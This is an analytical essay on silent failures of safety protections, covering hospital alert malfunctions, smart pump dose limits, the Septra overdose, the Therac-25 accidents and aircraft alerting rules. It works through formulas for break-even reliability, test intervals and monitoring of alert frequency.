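The same paper includes a survey of 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, nine from system testing, and six from reports on how the alerts were performing. Only two were very confident that their procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users, and none was totally confident.

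The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey does not give a reliable rate for hospitals in general. It also counts only malfunctions that somebody discovered, so users may appear to find most faults simply because the faults they cannot see are not counted. The later study *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) shows that the Boston hospital was not unusual. Similar faults recurred in different organisations and record systems, often after changes to codes, software upgrades or the transfer of alerts between computing environments.

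### A new nasal spray and an old list of drugs

An alert can also lapse when nobody has edited it or changed a code. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving the way a patient takes a drug. Alerts often rely on a list of drugs. If the list names only the active ingredient, it includes every form, from tablets to eye drops.

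One organisation had an alert that prompted doctors to offer smokers a drug to help them quit. The alert did not appear if the patient was already taking a drug on its list, which included varenicline. That was reasonable while varenicline came only as a tablet for people giving up smoking. In 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the spray was automatically added to the list. Smokers who used the spray no longer triggered the alert, even if nobody had offered them help to quit.

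At several organisations, an alert that recommended beta-blockers for heart patients did not appear for those who used the beta-blocker timolol as eye drops for glaucoma, because the software ignored how the drug was taken. One organisation's software had been set not to flag duplicate drugs taken by different routes. This makes sense for a shampoo and a tablet, but it also meant that doctors got no warning when they prescribed an injected blood thinner for a patient already taking one by mouth.

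These three faults suppressed alerts that should have appeared. The paper describes how only one of the three was discovered. One of its researchers saw a Facebook advertisement for the nasal spray, which prompted him to check his organisation's lists. Four other faults caused unnecessary alerts, and comments from irritated users exposed three of those. One doctor wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" when overriding a reminder to monitor blood levels.

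Such comments are direct evidence of what staff thought when an alert appeared, but the software collects none when an alert is missing. Doctors may have noticed that a heart patient needed a beta-blocker and prescribed one unprompted, or they may have assumed that the software would have alerted them if the patient needed one.

### Infusions outside the drug library

When an alert fails to appear, the doctor gets no reminder but still has to decide whether to order a test or treatment. An infusion pump begins delivering a drug as soon as the nurse presses start, so a missing check can hurt the patient within minutes. A pump programmed outside its drug library has no limits to check the rate against, as in the earlier tenfold example.

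The Joint Commission gives the example of a health worker on a busy ward who typed the wrong flow rate while programming an infusion outside the pump's drug library, causing a serious injury. The Commission describes the case only briefly and does not say whether the worker knew that the limits were off and trusted the number, or believed that the pump would still block a dangerous rate.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Infusion Pump Problems* (2019), a digest of incidents and recommendations, describes a lidocaine overdose in Singapore that may have contributed to a patient's death. A nurse meant to give the anaesthetic at 4.17 mL/hour, which was equal to 41.7 mg/hour. The pump had a separate field for each rate, and she typed 41.7 in the mL/hour field, so the patient received ten times the intended dose.

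The digest attributes the error to her inexperience with the pump and the lack of an independent check of her settings. It does not say whether a dose limit was active, and one would have helped only if it was below the 417 mg/hour she had programmed. Nothing in the account shows that she relied on the pump to catch mistakes, and her unfamiliarity with it is enough to explain what she did.

A pump fault can produce a similar error. On some older models, one key press could register twice. According to the Canadian branch of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nurse who believed she had entered 36 mL/hour had programmed 366. A suitable dose limit would protect against both this fault and human slips, but only for infusions that use the pump's drug library.

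Use of the library can vary greatly within one organisation. *Infusion Pump Problems* summarises work by Lehr and colleagues, who introduced 1,327 smart pumps in 45 departments. After two months, staff in all six intensive care units used the library for every infusion, while staff on the other nursing units bypassed it 34% of the time. Staff often ran secondary infusions, which go through the same pump as a main one, outside the library because they considered them low-risk. This is one of the few cases in which researchers documented what staff believed, and it differs from the belief that usually worries designers, which is that the pump will catch an error.

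Other staff may not know whether an infusion is protected. In an ISMP survey, most managers knew how often their hospital used the library, but more than half of the front-line staff did not. A nurse who takes over a patient at a shift change may check the infusion rates less closely if she assumes that everything her colleagues programmed has passed a dose check. This is an inference, since the survey did not ask about it.

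### Custom concentrations

Sometimes a nurse selects a drug from the library but types in its concentration by hand. As in the English fentanyl cases, the pump's dose check is then only as good as that entry:

dose delivered = dose on the screen × actual concentration ÷ entered concentration

An entry that is too low therefore causes an overdose, and to catch it the pump needs a separate limit on the concentration itself.

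Some pumps have a minimum concentration, but only as a soft limit. The pump warns that the concentration is low, which a nurse can easily take to mean the drug is weak and the risk small. ISMP, which reported this misunderstanding, recommends a hard minimum. It also found that staff sometimes chose the custom option even though the library already contained the standard concentration they needed. The hard limit on the standard option would have stopped mistakes that the custom option allowed.

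ISMP's account documents what nurses may think the warning means but does not establish whether they know the custom option has weaker checks. Both options start with the same library and lead to a screen showing a dose, so a nurse could reasonably assume they offer the same protection.

Other pump protections also depend on settings that someone else chose. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about alarms that detect air in the tubing. Air can block a blood vessel if enough of it reaches the patient. Hospitals can adjust how much air triggers the alarm on some pumps, and small children usually need a more sensitive setting than adults. If a nurse uses a pump set for adults on a baby, the alarm may not sound for a harmful bubble even though it is working.

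### The Septra overdose in San Francisco

A hospital can have several checks in a row and still give a huge overdose. In 2013 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, 38½ tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the same hospital, interviewed staff and described the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. Their recollections make the case unusually well documented, though knowing how badly it ended may have changed how they remember their doubts.

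**The doctor.** Septra's dose for a child depends on weight. At 5 mg/kg, a boy of about 38.5 kg needs roughly 193 mg, and a tablet contains 160 mg of the ingredient that doctors use to calculate the dose. The difference was more than 5%, so the pharmacist sent the order back for the doctor to enter the tablet's dose. The doctor entered 160, but the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram:

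160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg ÷ 160 mg per tablet = 38.5 tablets

According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, Wachter explained that staff ignored the computer's alerts and saw what they expected to see. The number was right, and they missed the wrong unit. The doctor may also have counted on the pharmacist to catch any mistake. Wachter's chapter *The Pharmacist* explains that the hospital did not allow an order to go straight from a doctor to a nurse. Relying on the pharmacist would therefore have been reasonable, but the rule does not show that the doctor did so.

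Benjamin Chan, the pharmacist who had asked for the correction, now had to approve the new order. A licensed physician had signed it (EyeWorld, 2017), and it contained the 160 he was expecting. He approved it, probably because he took it for the correction he had requested and checked whether the number had changed instead of working out the dose again.

Technicians in the hospital's small seventh-floor pharmacy filled some orders by hand. Wachter's chapter *The Robot* describes a technician reading a label, then pouring tablets from a bottle or tearing them off a strip. The Septra order went instead to a robot that the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot put 38½ tablets into bar-coded packages, which staff sent to the ward.

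When UCSF (2011) announced its automated pharmacy, it cited studies showing that barcodes and computerised ordering can help reduce errors. The writer Nicholas Carr, on his blog Rough Type, quotes Chan telling Wachter, "They eliminated the step of the pharmacist checking on the robot". Chan said they did this because the machine was accurate.

The robot packed exactly what the order specified, but a pharmacist checking its work might have noticed that the order made no sense. The hospital had removed that check because the robot made it unnecessary for catching packing errors, and so lost whatever protection the check gave against errors in the orders.

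Carr argues that a pharmacist or technician would "almost certainly" have noticed the problem if the robot had not filled the order. This seems too confident, since a pharmacist had just approved the order. But a technician would have had a better chance of noticing, because counting out 38 tablets is a much stronger clue than reading a wrong unit on a screen.

According to EyeWorld, the nurse had given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a vein, so she did not know how many tablets to expect. The order for 38½ tablets worried her, but when she scanned the packages, the computer confirmed the dose. A barcode check compares the medicine with the order, so it could confirm only that she had the number of tablets the doctor had ordered.

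The nurse unwrapped the tablets, which half filled a cup, and Garcia swallowed them all. Wachter told WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) that when he asked her what she had been thinking, she said she had thought what a good kid Garcia was to take so many pills, then began to cry.

MDedge's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* reports that Garcia later complained of anxiety, tingling and numbness. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) says the hospital's own analysis found many faults in its systems. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter said that the hospital had expected digital systems to fix such errors, but that the system was partly to blame in this case.

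### Why the later checks did not help

No step in this process had a hard limit on the size of a single dose. The alerts that appeared were soft limits that staff could continue past. A hard maximum of even ten tablets would have stopped the doctor from submitting the order.

The remaining checks mostly tested whether one step matched the step before. Several checks protect a patient much less if they all tend to miss the same errors. According to Patient Safety Solutions, supervisors miss at least 10% of errors in other people's work. If three people each miss one error in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one error in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the second and third simply trust the first, one in ten does.

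The nurse's case fits the definition of automation bias better than most, because there is evidence that she doubted the dose and set her doubts aside after the computer confirmed it. The doctor's and pharmacist's errors fit it less well. They misread a unit, which people also do on paper, although a paper order would probably have stated the number of tablets.

A Canadian nurse who gave a patient far too much insulin did something similar. According to Patient Safety Solutions, she gave the large dose that the system had confirmed and only afterwards checked whether it was right. She then tested the patient's blood sugar and gave concentrated glucose, which prevented serious harm. Patient Safety Solutions claims that in earlier times a nurse would have checked first. That may be so, but nurses also gave wrong doses from paper orders, and a single case can't show whether they used to check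 more often.

*A Weighty Mistake* (Bokser, 2013), published in the same year as the Septra overdose, used a dosing error in a 17-month-old child to teach doctors how computerised ordering can introduce complacency. Better warnings to staff would not have supplied the missing limit, however. Hospitals can test for such gaps directly. The Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals, has them enter simulated orders to see what their software catches. In 2015, the software failed to flag 39% of the potentially harmful orders and 13% of the potentially fatal ones, according to *Clinical Decision Support Malfunction* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2016).

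Hospitals can also use real mistakes as test cases. For *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, pharmacists took faulty orders for children that the hospital's ordering software had caused and re-entered them in a test copy, five years after the hospital introduced the software. They recorded whether it now blocked each order, showed a warning, guided the user away from the error or did nothing. A hospital that compares such results with what its doctors expect can find out, before a patient is harmed, which protections they wrongly assume they have.

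### Therac-25

Staff at UCSF had to infer how much the checks would catch, but operators of the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, had received explicit assurances on this point. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account.

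The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much more intense electron beam at a metal foil. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the machine fired the intense beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam could hit the patient directly.

On the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, software mainly made the machine easier to operate. The designers of the Therac-25 had the software check for safety and removed many of the hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine from operating in a dangerous state. Computing Cases' *System Safety* concludes that the software became almost completely responsible for safe operation. An operator would have had no way to notice the difference in ordinary use, when neither kind of protection intervenes.

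*The Operator Interface* quotes a Therac-25 operator's testimony that she learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms", which she took to mean that it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient. Hospitals received the same assurance, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Therac-25 Case Narrative*. The belief she described was a natural one to draw from that training, though someone who testifies after an accident has a reason to stress what others told her.

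She also testified that the machine often stopped and reported a low dose rate or a tilt, and that she would turn it back on. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators would have learned from these interruptions to treat a stop as a nuisance, which weakens compliance, and the testimony supports this effect fairly well. The interruptions may also have strengthened reliance, since a machine that stops so readily over small problems seems unlikely to keep running during a large one, but this is a guess.

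In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her skin after radiation treatment. Leveson and Turner report that staff continued to treat her with the same machine, and that nobody accepted it had malfunctioned until after later accidents. The manufacturer, AECL, had modified the machine in September because of an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Staff who believed an overdose was impossible would have looked for another cause of the stripes, and the recent modification may also have reassured them. But skin reactions can also follow correct radiation treatment, so the delay alone does not prove that staff trusted the machine too much.

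Specialists held similar beliefs. A medical physicist quoted in *The Therac-25 Incidents* wrote that the profession had become "perhaps a little complacent about safety". Dekker and Hollnagel would object that "complacent" explains nothing, but the physicist also described what he and his colleagues had assumed: that manufacturers knew how to design for safety, that codes and regulations guided them, and that the machines' excellent record was a reason for confidence. That record came largely from earlier designs.

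In February 1987 AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent protection against many possible hardware failures and software errors. Fixing individual software errors as they were discovered had not made the machine safe, because there was no other protection against the next unknown error.

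Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and tested the software. The accidents are also unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the software's requirements, such as omissions, and relatively few from errors in the code. The Septra overdose is closer to the common pattern, since the ordering software multiplied correctly but had no hard limit to block the resulting dose.

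About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, wrote that where designers still include hardware backups, software often controls those too.

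## Working out how dependable a protection must be and how often to test it

A protection that fails too often can be worse than no protection, because people who rely on it catch fewer errors themselves. The failure rate at which it becomes worse depends on how many fewer errors they catch. Figures in these calculations are illustrative unless they come from a named study, and an organisation should replace the illustrative figures with results from its own withdrawal tests and records.

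### The break-even point

Suppose nurses who work without smart pumps miss 10% of dangerous settings (m₀ = 0.10), and nurses who have come to rely on the pumps miss 40% (m₁ = 0.40). The dose check works 99% of the time (a = 0.99), and while it works it stops 95% of dangerous settings (s = 0.95). A dangerous setting reaches the patient only if both the nurse and the pump miss it:

share reaching patients = m₁ × (1 − a × s) = 0.40 × (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.024

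The pumps have cut the share from 10% to about 2.4%, but during a lapse that nobody notices it is 40%, four times as high as before the hospital bought them.

The pumps break even when the share with them equals m₀. Solving for a gives:

break-even a = (1 − m₀ ÷ m₁) ÷ s = (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.79

If the check works less than 79% of the time, patients would be safer without it. They would also be safer without a check that stops fewer than 75% of dangerous settings, however reliably it runs.

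This calculation can use results from the withdrawal experiments directly. Skitka's students missed 3% of critical events without the automated monitor. With it, they missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, so the monitor needed to announce about 93% of events to break even. It announced 94%, which left almost no margin. The prescribing alerts that Lyell and colleagues tested needed to be right for only about 41% of unsafe prescriptions, because students without alerts already missed nearly half of them. That figure allows for the unsafe prescriptions that students wrote despite a correct alert. Any soft limit needs the same allowance, so s should count only the errors that a warning stops, not all those it detects.

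People may also rely more on a protection as it becomes more dependable. If m₁ rose to 80%, the break-even point would rise from 79% to 92%. An organisation should therefore measure m₁ with staff who are used to the protection working as well as it normally does.

The formula multiplies the two miss rates, which assumes that the nurse's misses are independent of the pump's. But both may miss the same errors. For example, a slightly excessive dose can look reasonable to a nurse and also fall within the pump's limits. In the worst case, nurses miss all of the 5% of dangerous settings that a working pump misses. While the pump works, 5% of dangerous settings then reach patients instead of 2%, and the break-even point rises to about 86%.

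The formula also assumes that the protection is no more likely to be missing when a hazard arises than at other times. On Air France 447, the blocked speed probes both created the emergency and removed the stall protection. So a should be the share of hazards for which the protection works, which can be far lower than the share of hours when it works.

### How much risk remains when no warning sounds

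Suppose 1% of infusions have a dangerous setting, and the pump also gives false alarms for 5% of the safe ones. In 10,000 infusions, 100 are dangerous. A working check warns about 95 of these and says nothing about the other five. It also stays silent for 9,405 of the 9,900 safe infusions. The risk that remains when a working pump gives no warning is therefore:

5 ÷ (5 + 9,405) ≈ 0.05%

If the check has stopped working without anyone knowing, the pump stays silent for all 10,000 infusions and the risk is still 1%, about 19 times the risk when a working check is silent. Improving the check widens this gap. If it caught 99% of dangerous settings instead of 95%, the risk after silence would fall to about 0.01% while the check worked, but would remain 1% when it had failed.

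Reducing false alarms makes it harder to notice when a protection has stopped working. The pump in this example gives a warning for about one infusion in 17, so a run of 50 without a warning would be unusual and might make somebody suspicious. If the hospital cut false alarms to 0.1%, a run without warnings would have to last nearly 300 infusions to be equally suspicious. Reducing false alarms is still worthwhile because staff take the remaining warnings more seriously, but the protection then needs more deliberate testing.

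### How long a hidden failure lasts

Engineers in the process industries have long worked with safety equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the example of a storage tank with a separate sensor and shutdown valve to prevent overfilling. If the valve jams, nobody notices until the tank overfills or somebody tests the valve. They call the time before discovery "unknown unavailability".

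For functions needed no more than once a year, the international standard IEC 61508 uses a measure called the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) explains that this is the average share of time the protection is unavailable. The simplest version uses only the rate of silent failures (λ) and the time between tests (T).

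Suppose a test has just shown that the protection works. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance that it has failed by a later time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this from one test to the next gives:

average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

When λT is small, this is close to λT ÷ 2, because a failure is equally likely at any point between tests and so lasts half the interval on average. The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs take no time.

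The result also gives the value of a for the break-even calculation, since a is 1 minus the unavailability. The table assumes one silent failure a year and the same illustrative nurses and pumps as before.

| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Dangerous settings that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | 16% |
| Six months | 21% | 10% |
| Three months | 12% | 6.4% |
| One month | 4% | 3.5% |
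| One week | 1% | 2.4% |
| No pumps at all | – | 10% |

With yearly tests, these pumps make patients less safe than having no pumps. With tests every six months, patients are roughly as safe as they would be without the pumps. Testing more often than weekly improves safety little, because about 2% of dangerous settings would reach patients even if the check never failed.

Lundteigen and Rausand note that the average does not depend on how often the protection is needed, so the formula can also apply to a pump that nurses use every hour. Ordinary use rarely reveals that a dose check has failed. If it did, the formula would overstate the problem.

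When a test finds that a check has stopped working, the fault has lasted on average about half the interval between tests, but it may have begun just after the last successful test. The hospital should therefore review all infusions since that test.

### Tests that miss faults or cause them

Many tests check only part of a protection. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) defines a partial test as one that can detect some failures but not others. Suppose a protection fails once a year, a weekly test finds 80% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until a yearly overhaul. The protection is then unavailable about 10% of the time, compared with 1% if the weekly test were complete. A complete test every three months would do almost as well. The failure light on Northwest 255's warning unit was a partial test because it could not detect a loss of power.

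Adding spare sensors helps less if a single event can disable several of them. Lundteigen and Rausand analyse a system that needs two of its three sensors to work. They assume that 10% of failures affect all the sensors at once, and find that these shared failures account for about 87% of the system's unavailability. The rinse that disabled two sensors at Perpignan caused a shared failure.

Tests have costs of their own. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, lists wear, new defects, equipment that staff put back incorrectly, and technicians who take the wrong component out of service. He describes human errors as typically the most important of these problems. He also gives a formula for the interval that minimises total unavailability, once the time lost to testing and repair is included:

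best interval = √(2 × (test time + share of tests needing repair × repair time) ÷ λ)

In his example, a component fails on average once in 10,000 hours, each test takes 25 hours, and one test in 100 leads to a 60-hour repair. The best interval between tests is about 716 hours, or roughly a month. For a pump that fails silently once a year and takes 15 minutes to test, the formula gives 66 hours, or about three days, if repairs are ignored.

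This interval is shorter than most hospitals would want, because the formula leaves out staff time. The formula also treats an hour of testing as equal to an hour of hidden failure. Testing does much less harm, because a nurse who knows that a pump is being tested can use another one. A quick test that needs no tools can be done far more often. Spanair's crews, for example, could have checked the take-off warning before every flight.

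When two protections cover the same error, it also helps to test them on different dates. According to Golay, if the protections fail independently, the average chance that neither is working is about three eighths lower when their tests are evenly spaced than when both are tested together.

### Hard limits in a neonatal unit

Infusion pump logs can supply some of the inputs for these calculations. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts over three years. It reports 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, which is about one in 2,300 starts, or roughly one a week. There were 50 in 2014, 46 in 2015 and 64 in 2016, although some of the 2015 records were lost because of a data fault.

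Some of these attempts were for doses up to 29 times the maximum. The researchers found misplaced decimal points, confusion between two drugs running at the same time, and single large doses that staff had entered as continuous infusions. If the 20 cases they reviewed by hand were typical, about 120 of the 160 were real errors, but with so small a sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 80 to 145.

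The log's count of 120 may overstate how many overdoses the pumps prevented. It includes only the errors that nurses had failed to catch before pressing start, and nurses who rely on the pump may catch fewer. If reliance had raised their miss rate from 10% to 40%, as in the illustrative case, nurses without the pumps would have caught about 90 of the 120 themselves, and the pumps would have prevented only the other 30. The study had no comparison group without pumps, so it cannot show how many overdoses they prevented.

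The logs say more about coverage. Staff ran 13% of infusions in a basic mode with no dose limits, and only 60% of the entries in the drug library had a hard maximum. If staff used all the entries equally often, hard limits covered about 0.87 × 0.60 = 52% of starts. Rearranging the break-even formula shows how much reliance such coverage can tolerate:

largest tolerable m₁ ÷ m₀ = 1 ÷ (1 − a × s) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.52 × 0.95) ≈ 2

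On these assumptions, the hard limits reduce gross overdoses only if the share that nurses miss less than doubles when they rely on the limits. If every entry in the library had a hard maximum, the limits would reduce gross overdoses even if that share rose nearly sixfold.

The true tolerance is probably higher than two. Staff told the researchers that the library offered too few intravenous fluids, so many of the infusions in basic mode may have been fluids rather than dangerous drugs. Nurses who choose basic mode may also know that it has no limits and check more carefully. Soft limits also stopped some errors, since staff cancelled or reprogrammed 2,093 infusions after a soft maximum warning. A hospital can improve on this estimate by counting coverage separately for its most dangerous drugs.

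It should also look for infusions that staff restarted in basic mode soon after a hard stop. The researchers mention that cancelled infusions can restart this way. When that happens, the log records a successful block, but the patient may still receive the overdose.

### Watching how often alerts appear

Logs can also reveal protections that have stopped working, because a sudden halt in an alert that normally appears 80 times a month suggests a fault. In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017), one of the researchers looked at charts of how often each of 226 alerts had appeared at a hospital in Oregon. The records ran from January 2010 to July 2015 (Kassakian, 2016, *Clinical Decision Support Malfunctions*).

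Twenty-one alerts had charts that looked odd. Investigation showed that four of these alerts had malfunctioned and eight had changed for legitimate reasons, while nine remained unexplained. Neither users nor the hospital's analysts had previously noticed any of the four malfunctions.

- An alert about the blood thinner enoxaparin depended on a dummy entry in the drug list. Routine maintenance put the real drug in the list, and doctors who ordered it no longer saw the alert.
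- Analysts switched off a flu vaccination alert after each season and had to remember to switch it on again. They forgot twice, both times while the person who usually did it was on leave.
- An alert about missing height measurements, which staff need for calculating chemotherapy doses, applied to a clinic whose code the hospital had retired.
- An alert about drugs for heart disease at least doubled in frequency after somebody edited its rule. Nobody could explain why.

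The researchers then tested whether statistical rules could replace the expert's eye. They used c-charts, a form of statistical process control, which factories use to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation. A standard c-chart draws a line at the average count and sets limits on either side:

limits = average ± 3 × √average

An alert that averages 80 appearances a month has limits of about 53 and 107. A monthly count outside those limits calls for investigation. Kassakian and colleagues also flagged two out of three consecutive points more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side, eight or more consecutive points on one side of the average, and six or more consecutive points steadily rising or falling. The last two rules matter for faults that spread slowly, like the one in the amiodarone alert.

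The method applied to 154 of the alerts. It flagged 18 of the 19 whose charts the expert had considered odd, a reported sensitivity of 95%, but it also flagged 44 whose charts the expert had considered normal. The sensitivity measures agreement with the expert, not success at finding real faults. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts had confirmed malfunctions, though some of the unexplained ones may have had them too. Reviewing 62 alerts is still manageable for more than five years of records.

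A c-chart cannot detect the death of a rare alert from a single count. If the average is below nine, the lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no alerts stays within the limits. A simpler rule is to ask how long a working alert would plausibly stay silent. If it appears at random, at an average rate r, then:

time after which silence has a 1 in 1,000 chance = 6.9 ÷ r

In a department that works around the clock, if an alert that normally appears 20 times a day has not appeared for about eight hours, staff should ask why. For an alert that appears once a week, they should ask after seven weeks. The neonatal unit would take about that long to notice if all its hard limits failed together. If the unit had 100 pumps and only one failed, the lack of alerts from that pump would not stand out for about 13 years, so somebody has to test it by programming an overdose with no patient connected.

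Charts also need a sound baseline. Kassakian and colleagues calculated each average over the whole period, including any months when the alert was broken, which can hide a long fault. They recommend a live dashboard that compares new counts with a rate already confirmed as correct. If the number of eligible patients varies much, the hospital should chart alerts per eligible patient.

Hospitals looking for problem alerts often start with the ones clinicians override most. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic and found that 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Ranking alerts this way helps reduce interruptions, but an alert that has stopped firing has no overrides and goes to the bottom of the list. A second list, ranked by the largest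 drop in overrides since the previous month, would bring it to the top.

Counts are less informative when a learned model decides whether to show an alert, because the model can produce the usual number of warnings for the wrong patients. In a simulation of a model that predicts low blood pressure, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* also tracks the model's inputs and prediction errors, using CUSUM charts, which add up small deviations until a lasting shift crosses a limit. For a shingles vaccination alert, *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* tracked the daily number of alerts and the share its model suppressed. Without that share, a fall in alerts could mean either that the model was working as intended or that something had broken.

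### Test patients

A hospital can test an alert by creating a fictitious patient who should trigger it, rather than waiting for a missing alert to show up in the statistics. The Leapfrog test does this with orders based on real incidents in which patients were seriously harmed or died, according to *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*.

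Such tests can separate faults in a product from faults in how a hospital has set it up. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* reports that one vendor's drug alerts scored 94% on the Leapfrog test when fully enabled. A hospital that uses the same product and scores much lower should first check which alerts it has switched off. Leapfrog's survey is annual, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, so a fault that begins just after one test could last almost a year before the next test.

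The choice of test patients matters as much as how often the tests are run. A test patient with the old drug code would have triggered the amiodarone alert throughout the three years when it failed for new patients. Testers should therefore create new patients and enter their orders the way staff do, on the live system where possible. They should also test each alert with a patient who should not trigger it.

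Passing a test is weaker evidence when the developers have already used the same cases to find faults. In *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice*, a new system for transplant patients initially caught 76% of the drug problems it should have. The team fixed the bugs and kept testing until it caught 100%. Testing it on a new set of patients would show whether the fixes worked more generally. A check would have to catch about 60 different errors in a row, representative of those staff make, to support a claim that it catches at least 95% of errors.

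### Checks after each software change

The formula for hidden failures assumes a constant failure rate, but changes to software often introduce faults. Testing an alert whenever someone edits it would have caught only one of the four malfunctions in Oregon, since the others came from a drug list, a retired clinic code and a missed seasonal reminder. Kassakian and colleagues considered it infeasible to retest every alert by hand after every change elsewhere in the system, because such changes are too frequent.

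Hospitals can narrow the task of testing alerts by recording what each one depends on, such as drug lists, clinic codes and outside services, and retesting the alert when any of these changes. The record must be kept up to date, which was a weak point of the Oregon hospital's manual notification system. Seasonal alerts need a task with a set date that passes to someone else when the usual person is away. Hospitals should also keep old versions of each rule. The Oregon system overwrote them, which made the nine remaining oddities harder to explain years later.

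Automated tests can cover what these records miss. Three of the four confirmed malfunctions made alerts disappear, a rate of about one disappearance a year for every 230 alerts. At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts and complete yearly tests would have about a one in three chance that at least one alert is not working at any given moment. If a program ran the test patients every week, the chance would fall below 1%. These figures are probably too low, because some of the unexplained cases may also have been faults.

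The program that runs the tests can fail silently too. It should send a report after every run, even when every alert worked, and a named person should follow up when a report does not arrive.

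## Telling operators that a protection is gone and training them to work without it

An organisation's engineers can learn from tests and alert counts that a protection has failed. The operator using it also has to find out, sometimes within seconds, and then do the job without it. Telling operators and training them are separate remedies, and one can work when the other fails. On Air France 447, one pilot announced the loss of the protections while the other was pulling the aircraft into a stall.

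### What US rules require when a system fails

Since 1970, American design rules have required airliners to warn pilots of dangerous system failures. The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022) covers any automatic system that an aircraft needs to meet handling standards. If a failure could become unsafe because the pilot did not know about it, the aircraft must give a warning that the pilot will notice without looking for it.

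Pilots must also be able to counter a failure at first by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. After any single failure, the aircraft must remain safely controllable at every approved speed and height, and its stall behaviour must still allow a safe flight and landing. This guarantee covers only single failures, and one event can disable several parts at once, as the rinse at Perpignan did.

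A separate rule, the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), ranks alerts by how quickly the crew must respond.

| Rank | When the crew must know | When the crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | No set time | Possibly, afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) calls for one tone for all warnings and another for all cautions, so the tone conveys only urgency and the crew must read the screen to learn what has failed. Every alert must give the crew the information they need to work out the right action, and must disappear when the condition ends. If the crew silence a faulty alert, the cockpit must clearly show that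 it has been silenced.

Ranking alerts by how urgently the crew must act suits an engine fire better than a lost protection, because the ranking has no category for a failure that changes which actions are safe. On Airbus aircraft, the change to alternate law is a caution. This is reasonable because the aircraft still flies much as before and the crew have nothing urgent to do, but a full pull on the stick is now dangerous.

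The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) fills part of this gap. Since September 2024, makers of newly certified aircraft types have had to provide "appropriate flightcrew alerting" whenever the flight controls enter a mode that significantly changes or degrades normal handling. The rule does not define "appropriate", and it does not apply to types already in service.

The same document covers some flight computers that limit the loads on the wings, which designers can take into account when they calculate how strong the structure must be. Aircraft structures normally have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. If a failure of the computers cuts that factor below 1.25, the crew must be told. As far as current technology allows, the aircraft must also report failures that reduce this margin before takeoff, while the crew can still decide not to go.

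### What the cockpit and the pump display

When an Airbus is in normal law, small green "=" signs on the flight display mark the limits that the computers enforce. When protections are lost, amber crosses replace the green signs, according to a post in the pilots' forum thread *AF447 Thread No. 3*. The central screen also shows a message that includes "PROT LOST".

The message is imprecise, because some protections may remain and the display does not show which level of alternate law the aircraft has entered. FlyByWire Simulations, a flight-simulator project, tells its users to open the status page to find out which protections are left. It adds that the same message appears in direct law, which can be distinguished by an amber instruction to trim by hand. If the computers reject all three airspeed sources, the markers for the limit speeds disappear from the speed scale at the same moment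 as the protection is lost, so the pilot can no longer see where the limits are.

A message such as "AIRCRAFT CAN STALL" would tell the pilot more directly what has changed.

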